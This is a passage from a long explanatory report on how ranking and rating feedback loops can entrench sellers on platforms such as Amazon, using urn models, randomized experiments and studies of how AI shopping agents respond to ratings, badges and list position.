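One complaint said only that the product was of low quality, which has no obvious connection with delivery. Other cases are less clear, since a broken jar may have been intact when it left the seller and then been dropped in Amazon's warehouse. The participants had only the buyer's words to judge by. The 30 complaints also covered eight subjects, so each percentage is based on only a few examples. The results therefore show that the rule is hard to apply consistently, but not how often Amazon misapplies it.

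People were almost evenly split on the policy, with 47 in favour and 45 against, but 69 thought any such policy should apply to all sellers, whoever handled their deliveries.

The audit's strike-through rates may no longer hold, because Amazon has since changed how it collects ratings. In *Update to seller feedback experience* (2025), Amazon announced that from August 2025 buyers could leave stars without writing anything, but would have to select a reason for any rating below four stars. Amazon said it would automatically leave out ratings based on dissatisfaction with the product. The notice does not limit this to FBA orders, so merchant-fulfilled sellers may now have some low ratings removed too. In the Indian version of the notice, Amazon said sellers could not use its normal appeal tool for ratings without text. One FBA seller replied that this left no way to remove a one-star rating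 caused by Amazon's own late delivery.

The affiliated merchants in the Indian survey have also left Amazon's store. FashionNetwork's *Amazon and Patni Group joint venture Appario Retail transfers inventory* (2023) reports that Amazon removed Cloudtail in 2022 and had begun to remove Appario. Inc42's *Clicktech Snaps Up Amazon India's Largest Seller Appario* describes Appario as the last major seller on Amazon India in which Amazon held a stake.

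### How much of the loop did the audit measure?

People in a survey may choose differently when they are spending their own money. They may also pay more attention to ratings that a researcher shows them. *Amazon Makes Bad Seller Reviews Worse*, an article from the online retail research site Marketplace Pulse, argues that seller feedback has little effect on sales or the Buy Box because few customers open the pages where it appears.

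If the Buy Box accounts for 80% of sales, at most 20% come from shoppers who choose another offer from the list. If correcting the metrics reduced the affiliated sellers' share among those shoppers by 26 percentage points and left the Buy Box unchanged, those sellers' share of all sales would fall by roughly 5 points. The effect would be larger if the Buy Box algorithm also responded to the corrected metrics, but the researchers could not test that.

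Dash and colleagues measured only parts of the feedback loop they propose: how often Amazon and its affiliates won the Buy Box, how much the strike-throughs improved FBA sellers' metrics, and how metrics affected shoppers' stated choices. They did not observe whether sellers won the Buy Box more often after their metrics improved, or whether the resulting orders improved those metrics again.

The measurements also cover different sellers, with strike-through data for FBA sellers in general and Buy Box win rates for Amazon and its affiliates. Amazon as a seller has no public feedback to strike out in the US, Germany and France, so the policy can't directly explain its wins there unless Amazon keeps a similar internal score for itself.

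## When does an early advantage keep growing?

Dash and colleagues measured parts of the cycle, but whether those parts produce a growing lead depends on how strongly each one affects the next. Two simple models help show when the lead grows. One tracks the gap between two sellers' scores, and the other tracks their sales.

### The gap between two scores

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and Ana and Ben start level. In each period, the platform's metric adjustment adds an amount d to Ana's lead. Her existing lead also brings her exposure and orders, which affect her next score. The loop strength b is the fraction of the lead that comes back in this way:

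next gap = b × current gap + d

In the kettle example with a bonus for last week's ratings, each point of Ana's lead brought her four more ratings than Ben. Those extra ratings were worth 0.2 points a week later, so b is 0.2. Striking out the complaints made d equal to ten points.

The gap settles when the next gap equals the current one. If we call that gap g, then g = bg + d, so g = d/(1 − b). For the kettles, g = 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 points, which gives Ana 125 buyers a week, as in the earlier table.

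The next table uses a smaller adjustment, d = 0.02, and shows Ana's lead at different loop strengths.

| Period | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.200 | 0.319 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.176 | 0.400 | 1 (the maximum) |
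| Eventually | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 (the maximum) | 1 (the maximum) |

When the loop strength b is 0, Ana's advantage stays fixed. A b of 0.5 doubles it, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or more, her advantage keeps growing until something stops it, such as the top of the scale or a shortage of buyers.

Over the first five periods, the results for b = 0.9 and b = 1 look much alike, so someone who watches a lead grow for a few weeks can't tell whether it will level off. Small errors in b also change the final gap a lot when b is near 1. For example, raising b from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the gap to 0.40.

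If the platform makes the adjustment once and then drops it, the gap is multiplied by b in each later period. After ten periods, an initial gap of 0.02 has almost vanished if b is 0.5, shrunk to 0.007 if b is 0.9, stayed at 0.02 if b is 1, and grown to 0.052 if b is 1.1. Withdrawing an unfair rule is therefore enough to restore equality only when b is below 1.

How long ratings count also affects the result. The kettle bonus counted all ratings to date, so Ana kept every point she had earned and gained another 0.2 for each point of her lead, which made b 1.2. If a platform never discards old ratings, b is at the borderline value of 1 even without feedback, and any feedback pushes it above 1. If ratings counted for three weeks, each point of lead would add 0.2 points three times, or 0.6 in total. Ana's lead would settle at 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 points, and she would get 150 buyers a week. If ratings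 counted for four weeks, she would get all 200.

On real platforms, b varies between sellers. If the default place goes to the seller with the highest score, a single point can decide which of two close rivals gets it, but a seller who is already 17 points ahead gains no exposure from another point.

### Sales that attract more sales

Mathematicians use the name Pólya urn for Heckman's scheme in which each red ball drawn adds more red balls. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses a broad family of such urns, which the economist Brian Arthur proposed as a model of competing technologies. Its example is the car market, where each electric car sold encourages more charging stations, which make the next electric car more attractive.

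For two sellers, the model can be written as:

chance that Ana makes the next sale = mAᵖ / (mAᵖ + Bᵖ)

A and B are the numbers of sales Ana and Ben have already made. The power p sets how strongly past sales attract new ones. The permanent multiplier in Ana's favour, m, is 1 if the sellers are equally attractive and 1.05 if Ana has a 5% advantage.

Suppose m is 1 and Ana has made 60 of the first 100 sales. Her chance of making the next one is 50% at power 0, 55% at power 0.5, 60% at power 1 and 69% at power 2. Her share tends to fall if this chance is below her current 60%, and to rise if it is above.

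When the power p is below 1, equal sellers end up with equal shares, whatever happened at the start. If Ana has a permanent multiplier m, the ratio of her sales to Ben's settles at m raised to the power 1/(1 − p). A 5% advantage (m = 1.05) gives her 51% of sales at power 0, 52% at power 0.5 and 62% at power 0.9. As in the gap formula, the loop enlarges a lasting advantage by a limited amount.

An early lead can still take a long time to disappear. According to a result that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, the imbalance between equal sellers shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power p − 1, where n is the number of sales and p is between 0.5 and 1. Halving the imbalance takes about a thousandfold increase in total sales when p is 0.9, but less than a sixfold increase when p is 0.6.

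When the power is 1, the shares of otherwise equal sellers settle at values that depend on early luck. If Ana and Ben each start with one sale, every final split is equally likely. If Ana starts with ten sales and Ben with one, she will probably stay ahead, but her share does not tend to grow. On average it stays at 10/11, or about 91%, and Ben's chance of finishing ahead is about one in a thousand.

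**When the power is above 1**, one seller eventually makes every sale. Either seller can win, and the early sales largely decide which one does. A permanent advantage no longer guarantees success. At power 2, in a market with many past sales, Ana will probably lose despite her 5% multiplier if Ben has sold over 5% more than she has. At power 1.1, he would need a lead of about 63%.

### Why a 5% advantage can win everything, very slowly

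Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that at power 1, any permanent multiplier eventually gives the favoured seller almost the whole market. Ben keeps making sales, but his market share falls towards zero.

The reason resembles compound interest. At power 1, a seller's sales bring further sales in proportion to their number, so both totals grow exponentially. Ana's grow at 1.05 times the rate of Ben's. If both start with 100 sales, and luck is ignored, their totals satisfy:

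A/100 = (B/100)^1.05

Ana's total divided by Ben's is (B/100)^0.05. To reach 60% of all sales, Ana needs 1.5 times as many as Ben, so B/100 has to reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. By then Ben has made more than 330,000 sales. The table shows how many sales the two need in total before Ana reaches a given share.

| Ana's share | 5% advantage | 50% advantage | 100% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 830,000 | 560 | 375 |
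| 75% | 1.4 trillion | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 12 billion trillion | 81,000 | 9,000 |

With a 5% advantage and sales of 200 kettles a week, Ana would need about 80 years to reach 60% of the market. Once Ben's share is small, total sales must grow about two-million-fold for his share to halve again. Over any period that matters to a business, a small multiplier at power 1 therefore does little more than a fixed advantage. With a multiplier of 2, however, Ana takes 90% of the market within a year.

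Luck can delay her further. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, study when two competitors are level for the last time, after which one leads for good. At powers up to 1, the competitor with the permanent advantage is certain to take that final lead. But at a power of exactly 1, if both start with one sale and the advantage is 5%, sales have to grow about a millionfold to halve the chance that they will draw level again. At powers below 1, the contest usually ends much sooner.

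### Counts grow with sales, but percentages do not

A metric can contribute to a feedback loop if extra exposure tends to raise it. Counts of sales, ratings or reviews rise automatically with exposure, but a percentage stays the same if the quality of service doesn't change.

Shoppers appear to give popularity counts a lot of weight. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) cites studies of Android apps and hotels in which popularity influenced people much more than average ratings did.

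But strong influence does not always produce a growing lead. Suppose shoppers respond to rating counts on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1,000 ratings to 10,000 impresses them as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that market shares then end up where they would have been if buyers had ignored past sales. Whether rating counts entrench a large seller therefore depends on how much a few more ratings sway shoppers once the seller already has thousands.

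Percentages can mislead when they come from a small number of ratings. A new seller who satisfies 90% of buyers has a 35% chance of showing a perfect score after ten ratings and a 7% chance of showing 70% or less. If exposure depends on the score, a seller who starts with a perfect score gets many orders and soon falls to about 90%, while one who starts at 70% gets few orders and has little chance to raise the score. The second seller needs about 30 more ratings to get from 70% to 85%, which takes less than three days at 80 ratings a week but more than six months at one a week.

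Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design*, model buyers who choose higher-rated products more often. They note that products with unlucky ratings then attract fewer new ones, which biases estimates of quality downwards. They also cite evidence from eBay that a seller's first negative rating is associated with a substantial drop in growth. That drop may partly reflect poor service rather than bad luck alone.

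### When a threshold cuts off recovery

A pass-or-fail limit on a percentage can favour larger sellers even when they are no better than smaller ones. Amazon, for example, requires fewer than 1% of a seller's orders to be defective. If a careful seller's true defect rate is 0.5%, the chance of breaking that limit is 39% with 100 orders in the measuring period, about 3% with 1,000 orders, and practically zero with 10,000.

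When Ben failed Amazon's eligibility check in the earlier example, the trap was temporary because his bad week eventually dropped out of the 60-day period. A minimum-order rule can trap a seller permanently. Suppose a platform features only sellers with at least 50 orders in the past 60 days, and Ben sells 300 kettles in that time when featured and 30 when not. If he runs out of stock for two months, he no longer qualifies when he returns, and he can't sell enough kettles to qualify again.

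### When the best product wins

The same loop can promote quality if the platform uses the right score. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) studies markets where people try a product before deciding whether to buy it, for example by listening to part of a song. It defines quality as the chance that someone who tries the product then buys it. The chance that a product makes the next sale is proportional to its visibility, its quality and its popularity so far. This corresponds to the urn model at power 1, with visibility times quality as the permanent multiplier.

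If the platform puts the product with the highest purchase rate in the most visible position, that product has the largest multiplier. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that this product eventually takes almost the whole market, even if others began with more sales. Ranking by number of sales does not guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 shoppers view Ana's kettle and 120 buy it, while 50 view a newcomer's kettle and 7 buy it. Ranking by sales puts Ana's kettle first, even though its purchase rate is 12% and the newcomer's is 14%.

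Giving the best product prominence may reduce sales at first. In one example, the best of three products is also the least familiar. Placing it at the top brings 0.458 expected purchases in the first round, compared with 0.463 from the ranking that maximises immediate sales. Over two rounds, placing the best product at the top brings 0.975 expected purchases, compared with 0.946 from the other ranking, because any early purchase of the best product makes people more likely to try it.

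The proof assumes that the platform knows each product's quality. In practice, the platform has to estimate quality, and seven purchases from 50 views are weak evidence that the newcomer's kettle is better. A high purchase rate may also come from a misleading description that buyers regret trusting. If two products are equally good, the one in the better position has the larger multiplier and eventually wins, so which product wins depends on how the platform breaks ties.

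A monopoly can be a problem even when the seller deserves it. Stanton, Ananthram and colleagues (2019) work at Etsy, an online marketplace where a few per cent of sellers make most of the sales. In *Revenue, Relevance, Arbitrage and More*, they warn that losing a seller who dominates popular searches could badly hurt the business. They also report strong evidence that sellers who make their first sale sooner are worth more to the marketplace in the long run, which is a reason not to let established sellers take all the exposure. Maldonado and colleagues find that, with a fixed ranking and a power below 1, better products can win larger shares without driving out the rest.

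### Does Amazon's rule form a loop?

The automatic top mark that Amazon gave FBA offers in Italy is a fixed advantage, because it adds to d in the gap formula and leaves b unchanged. The strike-through is also a fixed advantage if Amazon removes the same proportion of complaints at any volume. Either rule can contribute to a feedback loop only if something else turns Ana's extra orders into a better score for her or a worse one for Ben.

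The number of ratings could keep an early advantage growing. Amazon displays it, and Dash and colleagues documented its influence on stated choices in India, but the claim that ordinary growth in the count changes real purchases is an inference. If the Buy Box accounts for 80% of sales, the effect would reach only the other 20%, so a response strong enough to give b = 0.5 if every shopper compared offers would give only about 0.1. The loop could be stronger if Amazon's revised performance feature used a number of orders, because that number would affect the Buy Box directly, but the Italian decision leaves unclear whether it did.

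Another possible channel is that sellers join FBA because their rivals have. The benefits that encouraged them to join are well documented. The AGCM (2021) adds, in an English summary of its decision, that the Prime label let sellers reach more than seven million loyal members and take part in sales events such as Prime Day. Whether each seller who joins puts more pressure on the others is less certain. Suppose Ben has three rivals and a Prime offer is twice as likely as another offer to win the Buy Box, the low end of the AGCM's rough estimate. If nobody uses FBA, he wins 25% of the time. If all three rivals join, his chance falls to 14%, and joining them only brings it back to 25%. He would give up as much as 43% of his profit per kettle to join them, compared with 37.5% to join first. Under these assumptions, the pressure grows only modestly as more sellers join, and no FBA seller gains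 an edge over another.

Ben could also fall behind by losing orders. The performance limits and the FBA exemption are both documented, and together they can penalise a seller who uses FBA for only part of the stock. Suppose Ben has 1,000 orders in 60 days and a true defect rate of 0.5%. If he moves 900 of them to FBA, only the other 100 count towards his measured rate, and his chance of breaking the 1% limit rises from 3% to 39%. He can remove this risk by moving the remaining 100 to FBA too. The arithmetic follows from the rules, but we don't know how many sellers have switched for this reason.

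Since August 2026, Amazon has blocked individual offers rather than whole accounts, which makes the samples even smaller. If a seller has 50 products with 20 orders each and the same defect rate, about five products would exceed a 1% limit by chance. This assumes that Amazon doesn't require a minimum number of orders before applying the limit.

Re-estimated weights could have the widest effect, because they influence every Buy Box decision. The AGCM documented that Amazon estimated the weights from customers' behaviour, but the claim that placement inflated them is an inference. Suppose customers' real preference for Prime justifies a weight of 10, and each point of weight brings Prime offers enough extra purchases to raise the next estimate by 0.3. The weight would settle at 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14. If each point raised the next estimate by 0.6, the weight would settle at 25.

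The automatic top mark for performance could start this process even though the mark never changed. It helped FBA offers get into the Buy Box. Those offers also carried the Prime badge, so the resulting purchases could raise the estimated weight on Prime.

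## What happens when scores or early success are changed at random?

Ordinary sales records can't supply the value for loop strength that the models in the previous section need, but randomised experiments can provide a rough estimate. If researchers randomly choose which of 200 similar projects get a boost, the two groups are equally good on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the boost.

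### The same songs in eight separate markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab. It let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others at random to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds could differ only by chance.

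The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, so a popular song had a high download count but no better position. In the second, the site listed the songs by number of downloads, which also gave popular songs more exposure.

In both versions, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between groups of visitors who saw no counts. Both effects were larger in the second version, as expected if ranking adds to the influence of the counts.

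Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent visitors, who could not see what others had downloaded. In the worlds where visitors could see download counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. They suspected that having few songs and letting each person take part only once had also weakened its effect in the experiment.

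The early leads in that study arose by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately created false ones in a similar market with 12,207 participants. They inverted the download counts, so the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A platform that inflates the wrong scores may therefore lose sales as well as shift them between sellers.

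### False first votes

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested false votes on a working news discussion site, similar to Reddit, where readers could vote comments up or down. They gave some comments a false up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

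A false up-vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, calls this path dependence, meaning the final score depends partly on which votes happened to come first.

False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains. These comments ended up with slightly higher scores than the untouched ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the recovery to the site's users voting more on comments that already had a vote and generally preferring to vote up.

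If Amazon strikes out a deserved complaint, it raises the seller's record as a false up-vote would, and buyers may not correct it. An undeserved bad score may also be harder to correct on Amazon than on the discussion site, where readers could still see a down-voted comment and vote it back up. A seller who loses the Buy Box has fewer customers who could leave a better rating.

Buyers who know the product may correct rankings that are too high or too low. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports an experiment in a video-on-demand store, where the researchers moved films up or down a list ordered by viewers' ratings. Later ratings returned the films to their proper places fairly quickly. The researchers' tentative explanation is that customers already knew something about the films from elsewhere. Few shoppers know as much about how a kettle seller packs orders and handles refunds.

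### Gifts of early success

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) gave out early success at random on four websites. The table uses results quoted by Healy (2014) in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*. The figures exclude the success that the researchers gave out.

| Website | Random gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, where people fund projects | A donation to 100 of 200 unfunded projects | 39% attracted another donor | 70% attracted another donor |
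| Epinions, a site for product reviews | A "very helpful" rating for some of 305 new reviews | 11.4 positive ratings after 14 days | 14.9 positive ratings after 14 days |
| Wikipedia | An award for some of 521 highly productive editors | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
| Change.org, a petition site | A dozen signatures for 100 of 200 new petitions | Slightly fewer signatures | Slightly more signatures |

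The Kickstarter result allows a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Projects without a gift received 1.11 later donations on average and projects with one received 2.49, so each gift led to 1.38 more. Suppose every donation, including the gift, directly prompts r others. One gift then leads to r + r² + r³ and so on, which equals r/(1 − r). For this total to be 1.38, r must be about 0.58. The loop is substantial, but r is well below 1, so the effect of a single gift dies out. The estimate would be too low if the gifts led to more donations after the researchers stopped counting.

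The researchers then varied the number of gifts. Of the projects that received no gift, 32% later attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those that received one gift and 87% of those that received four. The difference between one and four gifts was not statistically significant.

Part of this levelling-off is unavoidable, because no more than 100% of projects can attract a donor. But returns also diminished when measured in odds, which have no such ceiling. The first gift multiplied the odds of attracting a donor by about six, while each of the next three multiplied them by only about 1.3. *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014) reports a similar pattern on Epinions, where four "very helpful" ratings did little more for a reviewer than one.

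According to the press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that small interventions can be enough and that they help people who start with very little the most. This suggests that a little early exposure on a platform would help new sellers more than established ones.

The petition result was the weakest of the four and not statistically significant. Van de Rijt and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2016 with 400 petitions and a wider range in the number of signatures they added. The more signatures they added, the more people signed, but they describe the effect as small. They think popularity counts may play only a minor role in the success of political campaigns.

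Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told Yong that all four websites were simple and special compared with the systems people care about most, such as careers and financial markets. Also, a Kickstarter project collects its money only if it reaches its goal, so an early donation makes success more likely even if it doesn't influence other donors.

### Hiring beginners at random

The experiments so far mostly added unearned votes or popularity. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, instead gave people a chance to earn a rating on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Employers there rate each worker from one to five, and the ratings appear on the worker's profile.

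Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours and offered them to 952 workers, chosen at random from the 3,767 applicants who asked for no more than $3 an hour. The workers who took part received ratings based on their actual performance. Pallais planned to give half of the 952 the usual short, vague comment with their rating. The other half would instead receive details of their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four.

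The table shows what happened over the next two months, not counting the experimental job.

| | No job from Pallais | Job with a vague comment | Job with a detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners who found work | 12% | 30% | About the same as with a vague comment |
| Beginners' average earnings | $10 | $27 | About the same as with a vague comment |
| Experienced workers who found work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
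| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One more ordinary rating nearly tripled beginners' earnings but had no detectable effect for experienced workers. As on Kickstarter, the first piece of evidence had a far larger effect than later ones.

The benefit seems to have come from the rating itself. Workers did no better while employers could see only that someone had hired them, and their prospects improved as soon as the ratings became public. But among workers who scored at least four, a comment revealing that they had missed the deadline cut their later earnings by $35 on average.

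A job from Pallais had raised workers' total earnings by an average of about $20 after two months and $66 after six. The gain was about $10 a month at first and between $11 and $12 a month afterwards, so it stayed roughly steady, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 1. Since oDesk kept the rating on the worker's profile, the rating could have produced a steady benefit even if the jobs that followed added nothing.

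Total employment rose and average wages fell in the job categories the experiment affected most, compared with the rest. The rise in employment suggests that the hired workers did not just take jobs from others. Pallais estimated that the market-wide benefits exceeded the cost of the experiment. By hiring mainly people with a record, employers had overlooked beginners who were worth hiring.

### How AI buyers respond to ratings, badges and position

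AI agents can now shop for people, and they may respond to scores differently than people do. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a mock online shop. Each agent saw a page with eight products in two rows and had to buy one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They created 500 such pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

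The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose it 10% of the time. The figures for badges and ratings come from the study, and those for position, reviews and price follow from its statistical model.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
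| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |

An extra tenth of a star influenced all three models more than a 10% price cut did. The platform's own badge had more influence than the extra tenth of a star on Claude and Gemini, and about the same influence on GPT-4.1.

These results also give a value for the power p in the urn model, which sets how strongly past sales attract new ones. In the statistical model, a product's chance of selection is proportional to its number of reviews raised to a power. If reviews grow in line with sales, that power is p. It was 0.42 for Claude, 0.50 for Gemini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Since all three are below 1, a product's early lead over an equally good one would eventually fade, though with GPT-4.1 total sales would have to grow about fourteenfold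 to halve it.

A permanent badge would have a much larger effect. Suppose only two products compete, and they are identical except that one always has the Overall Pick badge.

| Badged product's share of purchases | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| While both have equal numbers of reviews | 74% | 69% | 87% |
| After review numbers have settled | 86% | 96% | 98% |

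The second row extends the results far beyond the changes the researchers tested, so it is only a guide to the mechanism.

### Would AI buyers strengthen the link from score to selection?

The evidence is mixed on whether agents weaken the advantage of being first, as they should if they compare every offer on a page. In the mock shop, telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data.

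*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found less bias of this kind in a market that Microsoft simulated, where AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, regardless of their order in the search results. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third-listed business at least 57% of the time.

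Every model strongly favoured the business that replied first, even though the businesses were identical. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases the third almost never won. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer misses any better offer that comes later. This gives fast businesses a fixed advantage, which would become a feedback loop if they used the extra income to respond even faster.

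Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims of popularity in their descriptions, such as having more than 50,000 satisfied customers. These claims had little effect on the strongest models, but some weaker ones paid the dishonest businesses more often. In the mock shop, the platform's badge did influence the agents. A capable agent may therefore give much more weight to a platform's badge than to a seller's own claims, which would put the platform in a stronger position to steer sales.

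*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a milder preference for the first option. AI shoppers chose it in 56% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products differed little in other ways. For the models whose choices depended on price, first place offset a price difference of at most 3.2%. In the mock shop, by contrast, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The size of the effect depends on the model and on how the shop presents its products.

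A model's preference for certain positions on the page can also change when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products. Such an update could interrupt a feedback loop by moving purchases to products that had few, or it could start a new one. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the exact percentages from 2025 are unlikely to hold today.

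If many shoppers use the same model, sales could become concentrated even without a feedback loop. In the mock shop, the agents never chose some brands of stapler at all. People's tastes vary more, and a few would pick Ben's kettle because they like its colour. Customers can restore some variety by stating their preferences. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge.

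In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues studied AI assistants that advise shoppers but leave the purchase to them. They had 2,012 people choose e-books, some of which had been randomly picked to be sponsored. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that people chose the sponsored books substantially more often when an assistant actively promoted them than when the books were simply placed in search results. When Salvi and colleagues offered a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, they found no significant evidence that the persuaded buyers valued their books less.

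AI buyers probably strengthen the influence of ratings and badges, because they read every one and respond to differences that a hurried person might miss. This is a judgement, since Allouah and colleagues did not give people the same test. They also found that agents don't always respond to small differences. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a rival 29% of the time.

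### Which head starts lasted?

The boosts lasted longest where the people choosing had little other evidence. A beginner on oDesk had no record and a new comment had no votes, so the first rating or vote was the only one people could consider. Experienced freelancers did not measurably benefit from another vague rating, and well-known films soon returned to their proper places.

Quality affected the outcome most reliably for the best and worst songs. The best songs recovered after their counts were inverted, but most of the others did not. This gives sellers as evenly matched as Ana and Ben little reason to expect that quality would correct a distorted score.

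A single boost did not produce a runaway winner in any of these experiments. The Kickstarter effect had a loop strength below 1 on the simplest reading, and the oDesk effect stayed level. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues concluded that success breeding success may not be able to generate extreme inequality without differences in quality or some structural advantage. A platform that permanently favours one group of sellers gives that group a structural advantage.

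### One boost compared with years of adjustment

If the effects of separate boosts added up, a one-off experiment would be enough to predict the effect of a permanent policy. With the Kickstarter estimate of 0.58, an adjustment repeated every period would eventually produce a lead about 2.4 times its own size (1/(1 − 0.58)). This prediction is probably too high for a seller who already has thousands of ratings, because the fourth donation had much less effect than the first.

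Over several years, it could also be too low. Ana could count on the adjustment continuing and invest accordingly, Ben could give up, and newcomers could stay out. The experiments followed people for months at most, and nobody in them could plan on another boost.

Comparing boosted sellers with the rest can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose Ana and Ben would otherwise sell the same amount, and a boost moves 20 sales from Ben to Ana. She ends up 40 sales ahead of him, although she gained only 20. This matters little when researchers help 100 projects on a huge website, but Amazon's rules apply to every FBA seller, and those sellers compete directly with sellers who don't use FBA.

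The AI experiments measured how scores and presentation affect purchases, but they left out a different part of the cycle, the effect of those purchases on later scores. Each purchase in the mock shop was a separate choice, and in Magentic Marketplace neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier sales. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether an AI buyer's preference for highly rated sellers would grow into a feedback loop, or what would happen to ratings if most purchases came from agents that never left any.

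## How do recommender systems and AI leaderboards reinforce their own choices?

Recommender systems for songs, films and videos routinely decide which items get exposure and learn from the results, a case the experiments in the previous section did not resolve. The feedback is less direct on the best-known leaderboard for AI models, which supplies companies with data they can use to train their next models.

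### A record of what the system chose to show

A recommender system works in rounds, showing each user some items, recording their clicks, plays or ratings, and retraining on all the data so far to pick the next items. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) point out in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* that the usual way of retraining wrongly treats each round's data as independent evidence of users' tastes, even though the system's earlier recommendations determined which items users had a chance to rate.

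In their example, one film lover likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system shows both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more dramas, and each new rating reinforces that choice. The system ends up treating two people with different tastes as identical. Random recommendations would have revealed the difference as soon as they included a science fiction film.

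A recommender system can favour the wrong genre even when every rating is honest, because users can't rate films they aren't shown. Suppose 70% of users would enjoy science fiction and 60% would enjoy drama, and the system tries a film from each genre on ten people. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer like the science fiction film. If that happens and six like the drama, the system shows only dramas from then on. A million more ratings will confirm that 60% of people enjoy drama, while the estimate for science fiction stays at 50% or lower. Drama's lead doesn't grow, but further ratings of dramas can't correct it.

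### How a better position inflates clicks

People click less on items further down a list, even when the items are equally good. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate earlier measurements of this effect with a formula in which an item in position n gets n^−0.8 times the clicks it would get in first place.

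| Position | Clicks, if first place gets 100 | Extra appeal needed to match first place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 57 | 74% |
| 3 | 42 | 141% |
| 5 | 28 | 262% |
| 10 | 16 | 531% |

As with the search results described earlier, a system that ranks by raw clicks treats the extra clicks as a sign of quality and keeps the first item on top. An item in second place can overtake the first only if it is more than 74% more appealing.

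This loop is limited because the leader can't rise above first place. If only position matters, two equally good items stay at 100 and 57 clicks per round. The system could remove the distortion by dividing each item's clicks by the figure for its position, but it would first have to measure those figures correctly.

### What repeated retraining did to simulated users

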